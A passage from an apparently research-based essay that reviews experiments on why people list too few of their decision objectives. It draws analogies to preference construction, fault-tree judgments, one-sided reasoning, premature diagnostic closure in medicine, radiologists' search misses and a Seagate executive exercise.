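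Still, the main result held with a different team, a different kind of decision and participants who were not business students. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found something similar for alternatives, though this is only an analogy: people identified less than half of their alternatives for important personal decisions when the full set was not obvious.

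### Whether the list creates the objectives

The objections so far mostly assume that participants already cared about the recognised objectives before they saw the master list. Research on how people form preferences gives some reason to doubt this. In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that preferences in important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions "are not simply read off some 'master list'"; people put them together on the spot, and the result depends on how the question is asked.

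The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Slovic ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, including one on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Players saw pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. In a typical pair, one bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average:

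- safer bet: 11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9
- long shot: 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9

Players chose the two bets about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot. Naming a price seems to focus people on the amount they could win, because both are sums of money, while choosing focuses them on the odds.

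The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, designed experiments to address them, and still found the reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where players made repeated decisions, received feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few people choose a business school under those conditions.

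Similar reversals occur with things other than gambles. In another experiment Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of participants reversed their preference this way. His explanation is that choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. Slovic, Lichtenstein and their colleague Robin Gregory concluded that people who design surveys of environmental values should work as "architects" rather than as "archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there".

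If the same is true of objectives, a student who reads "allows me to experience a new geographical area" may start to care about it at that moment. Reading the list would then have created the objective rather than reminded the student of it. It would be odd to say that the student had stopped searching too soon, since the objective did not exist during the search.

The gamblers in the casino experiment cared about both the odds and the winnings all along, and only the weight they gave to each changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the students' importance ratings than against the objectives they ticked on the master list. A student who rates networking 7 out of 9 might have given it a 5 if the question had come in another form. This matters because, without the ratings, there is little evidence that the missing objectives were important. Slovic also mentions that people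 bring new attributes into a decision to strengthen the case for one option, which is closer to inventing an objective. But the students ticking the master list had no particular option to defend.

Some researchers think the case for constructed preferences is overstated. Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that context often influences preferences, but argues that much of the evidence reflects how hard people find it to judge absolute values and trade-offs. He thinks people also have more stable, "inherent" preferences, which have the most influence when they experience something. After a night on a pillow, most people know whether they like it, whatever the label says. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, he also complains that researchers often used methods that made large effects likely. Another response, *Preference construction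 and preference stability*, argues that constructed preferences can be stable too, and that it is unclear what "inherent" means.

Carlson and Bond, two of the researchers behind the objectives studies, had taken a middle position in *Improving Preference Assessment* (2006). They treat a measured preference as partly a latent preference that the person already has and partly the effect of irrelevant features of the situation. The objectives people tick on a master list could be a similar mixture, some remembered and others adopted on the spot.

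### Telling a remembered objective from a new one

The week's delay in Study 2 doesn't help to separate objectives students really hold from ones that only seemed appealing on the page. The delay made students less likely to remember which objectives were their own, but the email showed them the same ten again. A better test would ask them to write a new list after a month, without any prompts. By then, the objectives that had only seemed appealing should mostly have faded. Even this test would not be conclusive, because people can forget an objective they really hold or keep one they got from the list.

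Another approach is to prompt people without showing them a list of objectives, so the list can't be the source of any they add. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw the names of broad categories, or when the researchers warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. This is probably the best evidence that people hold more objectives than they first write down, but it isn't decisive, because someone pressed to extend a list can make something up. The Swiss results also weaken the case. Haag and colleagues tried category cues and asked people to take someone else's perspective, but only the master list, which states the objectives outright, made a substantial difference.

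Researchers could also randomly give two groups different master lists, each including some plausible but unusual objectives, and later ask everyone how much they care about both sets. If each group cared more about the objectives it had seen, the lists would have done more than remind people of objectives they already had.

In *Gamifying and evaluating problem structuring*, Aubert, McConville and colleagues (2022) describe a card game they designed to help people think of objectives for wastewater management. They wanted the game to inform players "without telling participants what to think". But they based it on the Swiss master list, which had more objectives about environmental protection than about other concerns. They acknowledge that this could have encouraged players to write down more environmental objectives.

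The planned experiment would have compared the game with a workshop that gave people the same information on printed sheets, ideally with about 40 participants in each condition. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the workshops, leaving only a pilot with ten students in Uppsala and no control group. The full experiment would have shown whether the game worked better than the sheets, but not whether players were remembering objectives they already had or picking up new ones, because both groups would have seen the same suggestions.

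More recent evidence from consumers is just as hard to interpret. In *Search Changes Consumers' Minds* (2026), people searched for information about ethical issues in what they buy. Noticing gaps in what they knew or had considered contributed to changes in how important they rated different considerations. Among people with middling scores on a scale of ethical consumer behaviour, 85 of 120 comments described noticing a gap as a good influence on their decision. Among those with low scores, 29 of 77 comments reported no effect. Someone who starts to care about factory conditions after reading about them may have remembered an old concern or formed a new one, and would probably describe both experiences in the same words.

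If Simonson is right that stable preferences become apparent through experience, the most informative study would follow people after they had chosen. Researchers could give the master list to half of a group of students before their internships and ask all of them in September how satisfied they were. If students who never saw the list were also less happy in jobs where they met no interesting people, meeting interesting people must have mattered to them without prompting. If only the students who had seen the list were less happy in such jobs, the list would be the more likely source of that preference.

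## Why people stop listing objectives, and what makes them continue

People who list their objectives usually stop by choice, before they run out of time or space. Bond and colleagues gave doctoral students 25 numbered lines to list what they wanted from a dissertation topic. The students filled in about seven lines, then ticked about 22 objectives on a master list.

People may stop listing objectives because they can't think of any more, or because they wrongly believe they have finished. In the first case they need outside help, such as a master list or a conversation with a friend, while in the second they may only need a reason to continue. Three experiments the researchers reported in 2010, starting with the one on dissertations, are the best direct evidence on which explanation is right.

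### Too narrow or too shallow

Before running the experiments, Bond and colleagues asked 94 students to imagine buying a poster for their room from a website that sold thousands. The students wrote down what mattered to them in a poster, ticked the relevant items on a list of 36 objectives, such as "lifts my mood", and then explained why they had left some of these out of their own lists.

Of the 78 people who gave a usable explanation, about 49% described thinking too narrowly. One wrote that they "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". Another 36% described thinking too shallowly, with answers such as "lack of thought". Only 5% said there was no need to list objectives.

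An apartment hunter who thinks too narrowly might list the rent, the deposit and the heating bills, but nothing about the neighbourhood. One who thinks too shallowly might consider both money and the neighbourhood, but forget the heating bills and the noise.

The students' explanations are weak evidence, because people often don't know why something didn't come to mind. The two types of answer are also hard to tell apart. The researchers counted "didn't think about the obvious things" as narrow thinking, but it could just as well describe shallow thinking.

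The researchers looked for both patterns in the data from their 2008 studies. They divided each master list into four categories. For internships, these were tangible benefits during the internship, professional skills, later job offers and psychological benefits. For each student, they ranked the categories by how many objectives the student had thought of without help. They compared these numbers with those expected if the student were equally likely to think of any objective he or she later ticked. For example, a student who had thought of 6 of 14 ticked objectives, or 43%, would be expected to have thought of about 43% of the ticked objectives in each category.

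In the first of the three studies, students thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest, where the researchers expected 1.84 and 1.36. The other two studies followed the same pattern, and the researchers concluded that the students' thinking was too narrow.

But this comparison is flawed because a student's fullest category is, by definition, the one in which the student did best, so it will usually be above the average even if only luck decides which objectives come to mind. Similarly, if four people each toss a coin ten times, whoever gets the most heads will usually have more than five by chance alone.

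Suppose a student has 14 relevant objectives, with four in each of two categories and three in each of the other two, and thinks of six of them at random. On average, the fullest category will contain about 2.5 of the six and the emptiest about 0.6. The figures for actual students were 2.60 and 0.58, so the data give little reason to think that they got stuck in one category. A better test would use the order in which people write their objectives down. If people tend to stay within a category, neighbouring objectives on their lists should come from the same one more often than they would by chance.

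Students missed objectives even in their fullest category, and this was the evidence for shallow thinking. It adds little to the original finding, because people who miss half of their objectives will probably miss some in every category.

### Category headings and examples

If people think too narrowly, showing them the names of the categories they have neglected should help. In the dissertation experiment, the 20 students who completed the study first listed their objectives without help. They then turned to a page with five headings: academic and personal objectives while a student, professional and personal objectives after graduating, and "other".

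The headings prompted them to add 4.5 objectives on average, and these additions matched 2.9 of the objectives they later ticked on the master list. A week later, they rated the importance of the added objectives at 7.3 out of 9, compared with 7.7 for the original ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the additions, about nine of the 22 objectives they ticked matched nothing they had written on either page.

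The students got the headings and a second chance to think at the same time, so either could have helped them. In the next experiment, MBA students therefore had only one attempt. They were asked to imagine that they had not yet chosen a business school, and 158 of them completed the task correctly. Some received blank lines, and others headings for professional and personal benefits and costs. A third group received lines with examples on the first four: "school reputation", "core marketing quality", "school ranking" and "faculty reputation".

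| | Blank lines | Category headings | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives listed (average) | 9.2 | 12.7 | 10.5 (adjusted) |
| Ticked objectives missed (average) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 10.8 |

Students given headings listed 3.5 more objectives than students given blank lines, but missed just as many of the objectives on the master list. Bond and colleagues suggest that the headings led students to write more specific objectives without making their lists more complete. For example, a student might write "low tuition" and "low living costs" instead of "affordable".

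The examples did not help. Students who saw them listed 12.2 objectives on average, including the four examples. Students with blank lines had thought of an average of 2.24 of those four by themselves, so the researchers subtracted the other 1.76. The adjusted figure, about 10.4, was not reliably higher than the 9.2 for students who had no help.

The examples may even have done harm, since students who saw them missed about three more objectives on the master list. A similar effect appears in memory experiments, where seeing part of a list can make it harder to recall the rest. Three of the four examples were also about prestige, which may have drawn attention away from things like cost and location.

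However, some of this difference may come from how students compared their lists. If they did not count the printed examples as their own, any of the four they ticked would have counted as missed. Students with blank lines matched 2.24 of the same items to their own lists, so this alone could explain most of the gap. Either way, the researchers' advice to list one's own objectives before looking at a template or talking to others is sensible.

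### Telling people that something is missing

In the largest experiment, 295 students in an MBA decision-making class listed an average of 6.4 objectives each for a summer internship, as part of an online assignment. Bond and colleagues then randomly divided the students into six groups and asked each group to add to their lists in a different way.

One group was asked only to review their lists and add anything they had missed. The other five first read a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, and that the missing ones are just as important to them. The warning added that most people can find more without much extra effort. Each of these five groups was then asked for something different: any further objectives, at least three more, at least six more, at least nine more, or any further objectives under four category headings.

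| Request | Objectives added (average) | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning made the biggest difference. Only one in five students who just reviewed their lists added anything, compared with nearly nine in ten of those who read the warning.

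Category headings produced only 0.8 more objectives than the warning alone, and that difference could be due to chance. Category cues made little difference in the Swiss wastewater study either. Narrow thinking may still be part of the problem, but categories don't seem to help people much once they know their list is incomplete.

Students listed more objectives when given higher targets, but fell further short of them. Raising the target from three to nine added 1.8 objectives, or about 0.3 for each extra one requested. Students asked for at least nine listed fewer than five on average, although they had 12 lines to fill. Either they were running out of objectives by then or they had lost interest in the exercise.

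### Whether people stop before they run out

The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so those who only reviewed their lists could presumably have added about as many objectives as those who read the warning.

Memory researchers have seen the same thing with words. Bond and colleagues describe a 1966 experiment in which the psychologist Endel Tulving had two groups learn a list of 36 words. One group reread the list after every attempt to recall it. The other could reread it only after getting stuck three times, yet learned the words in about the same total time. Many words that people couldn't recall at first came back when they tried again.

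It is harder to check whether an added objective matters to someone than whether a recalled word was on the list. Students in the internship experiment rated their added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9). But most of them had just read that missing objectives are as important as listed ones, which may have influenced their ratings.

They also rated only objectives from the master list, so an objective that a student invented to reach the target would not have lowered the average rating if it matched nothing on that list. A numerical target makes such padding tempting. A student with three lines left to fill can split "good pay" into "good salary", "signing bonus" and "paid travel".

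The increase from 0.55 to 2.77 is therefore the most convincing result, because neither group had a number to reach. Still, students who had read that most people can find more objectives may have felt some pressure to add something.

This result seems to conflict with the 2008 paper, which argued that low effort was not the reason for short lists. As the previous section described, the students who listed the fewest objectives were not those who recognised the most new ones, and students who had a week to think about internships still missed about half. Yet in 2010, a paragraph of encouragement was enough to get people to continue.

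The findings are compatible if the students were willing to think but believed they had finished, because extra time doesn't help people who don't suspect that anything is missing. For example, someone can care a great deal about a summer internship and have a week to think about it, but stop listing objectives after the first evening because the list already looks complete.

This also fits the stopping rule described earlier. A student who thinks another round of search is very unlikely to change the decision has no reason to continue, and the mistake is in that estimate. The warning corrected the estimate by telling students how often other people's lists turn out to be incomplete, which they could not have learned from their own lists.

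Another possible explanation is that some students didn't try hard the first time. The internship lists were homework, assigned along with unrelated tasks. Some students may have known they could list more objectives, and added them because the warning made it awkward to hand in the same list again. To test this, researchers would need to ask people how complete they think their lists are before warning them. In the dissertation experiment, the researchers asked this after the second attempt, but they don't report the answers.

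Stopping early probably explains only part of the shortfall. The doctoral students had missed about 12 of the objectives they ticked on the master list, and they added only about three of these on their second attempt. Bond and colleagues also found that even after their most successful prompts, people selected many more objectives from a master list. Students may have had some of the remaining objectives in memory but found them too hard to recall without a cue, and they may have adopted others when they saw them on the list.

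### When an incomplete list looks complete

Research on other kinds of search suggests four possible reasons why people feel finished too soon. An incomplete list may look complete to them, they may stop once their view makes sense, they may want any firm answer, or they may want to protect an answer they already like. None of the experiments behind these ideas asked people to list their objectives, so the ideas apply to goals only by analogy.

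The best evidence that incomplete lists look complete comes from studies of fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches. Engineers use them to estimate the risk of accidents in complicated systems such as nuclear power stations. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they first published in 1978, in which college students looked at a fault tree for a car that won't start.

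The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, mischief and "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. One group of 93 students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three of the branches missing.

If people notice that branches are missing from a tree, they should assign more failures to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems. Students whose tree lacked the first three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there.

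| Who judged the tree | Missing branches | Expected share for "other" | Actual share for "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

Students assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could see. For instance, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% in the first group, even though the instructions said that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

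The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, but Slovic and colleagues concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The study's figures suggest that experience helped somewhat more than that. A separate group of 13 mechanics judged the full tree, and their answers imply that the missing branches were worth 38 percentage points. Mechanics who saw the shortened tree moved about 16 of those points to "other", or 41%. Students who saw the same shortened tree moved only 16% of the share they should have. This difference is uncertain because there were so few mechanics, and even the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing.

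Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people leave little for "other" mainly because they underestimate causes that don't easily come to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to made the problem worse. To study this, they had people think of causes themselves and sort causes into branches. They also tested whether people leave little for "other" because they reasonably assume that whoever drew the diagram included the most important causes. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and found that credibility explained none of the effect.

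A list of objectives could mislead the person who wrote it in the same way, which could be why most of the internship students who reviewed their lists added nothing. But those students were reviewing their own lists, whereas the people in the fault-tree experiments were judging someone else's diagram and estimating facts about cars.

Researchers could test the analogy directly by showing people lists of objectives with some major ones missing, and asking them to divide 100 points of importance between the listed objectives and "everything else that matters to me". If objectives work like car faults, people will give far too few points to everything else.

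The fault-tree research also gives a reason to be careful with targets for the number of objectives. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; reprint of their 1978 paper) reports that a branch seemed more important when it was presented as two branches. If the same applies to objectives, a student who splits "good pay" into three objectives to reach a target may give pay too much weight.

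### Stopping once a view makes sense

People may also stop when they have enough reasons to make their view seem sensible. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019), a report written in 1986 by the education researcher David Perkins, describes twelve experiments on how people reason about public issues.

In one study, 20 high school students had 15 minutes to write down their thoughts about a contested issue, either school funding or a freeze on nuclear weapons. The instructions asked them to show how to think well about the issue, not to persuade anyone. They took about ten minutes on average, and all but one said they had enough time. They averaged 3.5 arguments for their own side and only 0.7 for the other.

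An interviewer then gave the students a series of general prompts, including a request for a set number of further arguments. The prompts contained no information about the issue, yet the students came up with 3.8 more arguments for their own side and 4.9 more for the other. Arguments for the other side rose from about 16% of the total to 45%.

Before the interviewer asked for more arguments, the students had thought of most of the arguments they considered strongest for their own side, but few of those they considered strongest for the other side. When they chose the two strongest arguments for each side, an average of 1.55 of the two for the other side were ones they had thought of only after being asked for more, compared with 0.38 for their own side. Baron concludes that the students' initial bias came from a lack of effort rather than a lack of knowledge.

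These results fit the idea that people stop once their view makes sense. A few supporting reasons are enough to make a position seem reasonable, and looking for objections can only make it seem less reasonable. Perkins also found that people who reason without help typically run out of ideas within about five minutes.

Simply asking for more reasons was less effective than the interviewer's prompts. In a separate experiment, 20 students wrote about one issue and were then explicitly asked for as many reasons as possible on both sides of another. Their arguments for the other side rose from 0.8 to 2.0, but those for their own side fell from 3.1 to 2.5.

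The two experiments are hard to compare, though, because students in the second moved on to a new issue instead of returning to the old one, and some may have been short of time. Still, like the MBA students who only reviewed their lists, these students did less when given a general request than others did when pressed harder.

More intelligent people don't seem to search more evenly for arguments on both sides. Among the students who talked to the interviewer, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test gave more arguments for their own side at first (a correlation of 0.53), but not for the other side (−0.18, which could be due to chance). Perkins found the same pattern among 99 college and graduate students, with correlations of 0.37 and −0.08. High school students who could list more rules for good thinking gave a smaller share of arguments for the other side.

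Some people may stop listing objectives early because they think they should. Baron found that people who thought one-sidedly about abortion tended to give higher marks to thinking that considered only one side than to thinking that considered both, even if it came down against their own position. Someone with this attitude may see a short, decisive list of objectives as a sign of clear thinking.

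Arguments for or against an option often depend on objectives. A motorway next door, for example, counts against an apartment only for someone who cares about noise or dirty air. A person who looks for reasons not to take their favourite apartment may therefore discover objectives they had overlooked. If they look only for reasons to take it, they will mostly find objectives it already satisfies.

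Perkins came closest to studying people's own goals in an experiment with 39 adults who were facing a major personal decision, such as one about work, health or marriage. On average, the participants gave 4.7 arguments for the option they favoured and 4.0 against it. The same people gave 2.5 arguments for their side and 1.4 for the other when asked about the nuclear freeze. These results might suggest that people are thorough and fair when a decision matters to them.

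But these people had already spent an average of 125 hours on their decisions. They had also volunteered through posters seeking people who were in the middle of a major decision, so anyone who had decided quickly would not have replied. As Perkins points out, many people may make important decisions one-sidedly without noticing any difficulty. The experiment also counted arguments, not the objectives behind them, so we can't tell from it whether anything important was missing.

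### Wanting an answer, and wanting a particular answer

People may also stop searching because they want a definite answer and don't much mind which one. Kruglanski and Webster call this the need for closure, and they regard it as partly a lasting trait and partly a state that circumstances such as time pressure can bring on. An apartment hunter with a strong need for closure might settle on rent and distance just to stop thinking about what matters to them.

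The experiments on objectives didn't measure or manipulate people's need for closure. In the 2008 studies, students who had a week to think and students who had about 15 minutes both missed slightly more than half of their objectives. If urgency were the main reason for short lists, the students with a week should have missed far fewer. This is only weak evidence against urgency, because the two groups were making different decisions and some people want to settle a question quickly even when they have plenty of time.

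The effect of the warning doesn't show whether people stop because they want to be finished or because they believe their list is complete, either. In both cases, they might start again on learning that half their objectives were missing. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some participants a tight deadline and asking everyone how complete they thought their list was. If people under pressure stopped sooner while admitting that their lists were incomplete, the wish to finish would be a better explanation than a mistaken belief that the list was complete.

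People can also stop because they like the answer they have. In *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, suggests that someone with a hidden motive for choosing the current best option also has a hidden motive to stop looking at others. If they dislike the leading option, they have a motive to keep looking, and can tell themselves they are being thorough. Yudkowsky gives the example of the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had yet shown that smoking causes lung cancer, and who may have kept looking for other answers because he was a smoker and a paid consultant to tobacco firms.

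Yudkowsky suggests this without offering data. He describes one warning sign: someone stops at a comfortable conclusion while plenty of evidence is still quick and easy to gather. For example, they may not have checked an obvious website or spent five minutes by the clock trying to think of a better option.

The suggestion is about options and evidence, but it extends easily to goals. Someone who loves a loft beside a motorway has a reason not to ask what else matters in an apartment, because the answer might include quiet. If their list so far favours a duller place, they have a reason to keep adding to it until it includes objectives that favour the loft, such as high ceilings and morning light.

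Motivated stopping and the need for closure therefore lead to different predictions about which objectives people leave out. People who want a particular answer should mostly leave out the objectives on which their favourite option does badly, whereas people who want any answer should leave out objectives more or less regardless of which option they favour.

In the internship experiment, 141 of the students had already chosen an internship and 154 had not. Those who had chosen had a motive to defend their choice by overlooking whatever it lacked, so comparing the two groups gives a rough check on whether that motive shortens people's lists. Students who had chosen listed 6.2 objectives on average, compared with 6.6 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked for more, both groups added about 3.1 or 3.2.

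People who had a choice to defend did not list noticeably fewer objectives, but they may have listed different ones. A student with a well-paid but dull internship could have left out "interesting work" and added "paid travel", keeping the list the same length. Bond and colleagues compared only the number of objectives in each group, which would not reveal such a swap. To test motivated stopping properly, researchers could ask some people to list their objectives before seeing any apartments and others to do so after picking a favourite, then check whether the second group more often leaves out objectives on which its favourites do badly.

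## Early stopping by doctors, radiologists and managers

Most of the people in the listing experiments were students with no practice in searching for objectives. Doctors and radiologists train for years to search for what is wrong with a patient, and they sometimes stop early too. Their mistakes are only analogous to stopping a search for goals early. Managers are a closer comparison because they often have to decide on their organisation's goals.

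### Premature closure in diagnosis

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis and no longer considering reasonable alternatives. A doctor who decides that a patient's chest pain is indigestion, without ever considering a heart problem, may be making this error.

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) looked for the causes of 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, who treat general illnesses in adults. They found the cases through voluntary reports, hospitals' quality checks and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the errors involved an injury, and 33 of the patients died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and noted everything that had contributed to each error.

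They found nobody at fault in seven cases and identified 548 contributing factors in the other 93, about six per case. Organisational faults, such as poor communication, contributed to 65 of the 100 errors and faults in thinking to 74, so about 46 errors involved both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while lack of knowledge was uncommon. Most of these doctors apparently knew enough to do better, much as the business students could recognise objectives they hadn't listed.

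With six factors per case, premature closure can rarely have been the only cause. For instance, a doctor may have no reason to reconsider a diagnosis if the hospital loses a test result. The apparent causes also depend on which errors researchers collect and how they classify them. In *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, a study of malpractice claims, reviewers found failures of judgment in 79% of 181 errors and gaps in knowledge in 48%. The most common breakdown was a failure to order an appropriate test.

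Those reviewers knew how the lawsuits had ended, and their judgments about what counted as an error were only moderately reliable. Once a reviewer knows that the patient had a heart attack, it seems obvious that the doctor should have considered one. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website, warns of this hindsight bias and of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

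A more serious problem is that researchers chose these cases because they went wrong. Suppose doctors accept the first plausible diagnosis for 800 of every 1,000 patients, keep looking for alternatives for the other 200, and misdiagnose 10% of each group. Then 80 of the 100 errors would follow an early stop, even though stopping early did not make errors more likely. To find out whether it does in practice, researchers also need to know how often doctors stop early and are right.

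Collecting more errors doesn't solve this problem. Schiff, Hasan and colleagues gathered 583 for *Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (2009), mainly by surveying doctors at 20 hospital teaching meetings, but doctors can only report mistakes they know about. Random samples are better for measuring how often errors occur. According to Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024), a team led by Andrew Auerbach reviewed a random sample of nearly 2,500 records from 29 academic medical centres and found a diagnostic error in about 23% of the records and harm from such errors in 18%. But all these patients had died or moved to intensive care, so the sample left out patients who went home well after their doctors stopped looking for a diagnosis too early.

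To counter this, Ely, Graber and Croskerry suggest checklists, especially for cases that seem familiar, where doctors tend to be overconfident. A general checklist would make the doctor pause and reflect, much like the warning that led MBA students to add to their lists of objectives. A specific checklist would list diagnoses too dangerous to miss, much like a master list of objectives. Master lists brought out many more objectives than warnings did, so specific checklists may help doctors more. They also cost more to use, because a doctor may need a scan to rule out a disease, while a student can tick an objective for free.

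### Whether radiologists stop looking

In the 1960s, researchers noticed that radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another. They assumed that the first find satisfied the radiologist, who then stopped looking, so they named the effect "satisfaction of search". *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years. Cognitive scientists now prefer the term "subsequent search misses", because a radiologist can miss a second abnormality while still looking.

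The original explanation is that radiologists stop looking for abnormalities too soon because their goal is too narrow. If the goal is to tell normal images from abnormal ones, a radiologist can stop after finding one abnormality, even though finding everything wrong would require searching further.

Radiology experiments can test early stopping more fairly than reviews of past errors do. Experimenters can add an artificial lump to a real chest X-ray and see whether radiologists still find the abnormality that was already there. The experimenters know what the image contains, and they can compare the results with those for the same X-ray without the lump.

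When Kevin Berbaum and colleagues did this in 1991, radiologists missed the original abnormality more often when the lump was present, but they spent just as long on the image. A later eye-tracking study found that they also looked at the original abnormality for just as long. Adamo and colleagues describe another eye-tracking study in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Results like these led to the view that radiologists do not stop searching early, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* still took that view in 2016.

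Researchers have proposed two other explanations for why people miss a second abnormality. Finding the first may lead them to look for similar ones, or thinking about it may use up attention they need to find the next one. Both explanations have some support. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when these resembled the first. In another experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen after they found it.

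But total viewing time can hide an early stop, because it includes time spent studying what was already found. In a 2013 experiment with CT scans, which show the chest as a series of slices, adding a lump led readers to spend 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on all the others. Their total time hardly changed, even though they had cut short their search of the rest of the chest. Most of these readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists might behave differently.

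In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured search time more directly. They hid semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests and asked people to find all the "ghosts". Each picture contained no face, one face or two. Some faces were obvious and others were faint. The same faint face appeared alone for some participants and with an obvious face for others. They tested 60 members of the public and 18 radiologists at a conference in Vienna, and asked them to average no more than 30 seconds per picture.

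| | Public | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faint face when it was alone | 58% | 69% |
| Found it when there was also an obvious face | 48% | 50% |
| Time before giving up, having found nothing | 16.5 seconds | 31.9 seconds |
| Time before giving up, having found only the obvious face | 12.8 seconds | 21.2 seconds |

The times in the table are for pictures in which people missed the faint face. Both groups gave up sooner if they had already found an obvious one. The radiologists' times include a few seconds spent answering questions about the face they found, so they stopped searching earlier than the table shows.

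Members of the public who searched longer after finding an obvious face lost less accuracy on the faint ones. The correlation was modest (−0.32), so search time accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how much accuracy people lost. The other explanations could account for much of the rest. Hollingworth and colleagues also note that they would need to test radiologists on real medical images to show that the same thing happens in hospitals.

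Stopping sooner after finding a face may have been reasonable. Each member of the public saw 36 pictures with an obvious face, 12 of which also had a faint one, and 24 pictures without an obvious face, 12 of which had a faint one. The chance that a faint face remained was one in three after finding an obvious face and one in two otherwise, so by the stopping rule described earlier, a few more seconds of searching were worth less after a find. Participants didn't know the exact odds, though the practice pictures had the same pattern. In a patient, one tumour or fracture can make another more likely, and stopping sooner after finding the first would then do much more harm.

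Radiologists may also stop too early when they have found nothing. Eye-tracking research cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes more than a third of missed cancers to incomplete searches, in which the radiologist never looked at the area around the cancer. This may be because cancers are rare, so radiologists get used to finding nothing. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%.

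How long people keep searching after a first find seems to depend partly on how much they think is left to find. In one experiment that Adamo and colleagues review, people who expected a second target searched for longer. The MBA students behaved similarly when they learned that most lists of objectives are incomplete. This similarity is the best reason to take the radiology research seriously as an analogy for goals.

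Attempts to prevent second misses have had mixed results. Radiologists made fewer of them when they described their search aloud, perhaps because this made them more deliberate. Software that marked suspicious areas made no difference in one study. Injecting dye to make abnormalities stand out led to more misses, possibly by drawing attention away from the rest of the image. If the same applies to objectives, highlighting a few important ones could make the others easier to overlook, as the four printed examples may have done for the students choosing a business school.

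### Twelve executives and one company

The closest thing to a listing experiment among professionals took place at Seagate Technology, a maker of disc drives. Seagate had bought about a dozen companies to build a software business and needed to turn them into one firm with common objectives. Keeney began working on this in 1995 with Steve Luczo, the executive in charge, and Bond and colleagues reported the results in 2008.

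Keeney interviewed 12 executives separately for about an hour each. He asked what they hoped the new company would achieve, then prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders, society and their own careers. Afterwards he sent each executive a list of the objectives they had mentioned and encouraged them to correct it and add more. The executives had time, knowledge, a strong interest in the answer and more help than most of the students.

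Keeney combined the answers into 39 specific objectives. Each of the 12 executives had mentioned between 8 and 23 of them, with an average of 14, or 36%. The most common were "build integrated software" and "sustain growth", which nine executives each mentioned. Only seven mentioned "have significant profits".

Bond and colleagues say that executives listed 36% of the objectives they later recognised as relevant. This goes further than the evidence, because the executives agreed only as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. Unlike the students, they did not individually tick the objectives that mattered to them. An executive could accept "provide good benefits" as an objective for the company while regarding it as somebody else's job.

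The list also mixes means with fundamental objectives. "Hire and retain best employees" is at least partly a way to "increase shareholder value", so an executive who mentioned only shareholder value may have taken hiring for granted.

In one respect, though, the Seagate figures are more convincing than the students'. The researchers wrote the students' master lists, but the Seagate list came from the executives themselves and seems to have been nearly complete. At least two executives mentioned all but three of the 39 objectives, so leaving out one executive at random would have shortened the list by a quarter of an objective on average, and a thirteenth executive would probably have added very little. This depends on how Keeney grouped the answers, since narrower groups would have produced more objectives that only one executive mentioned.

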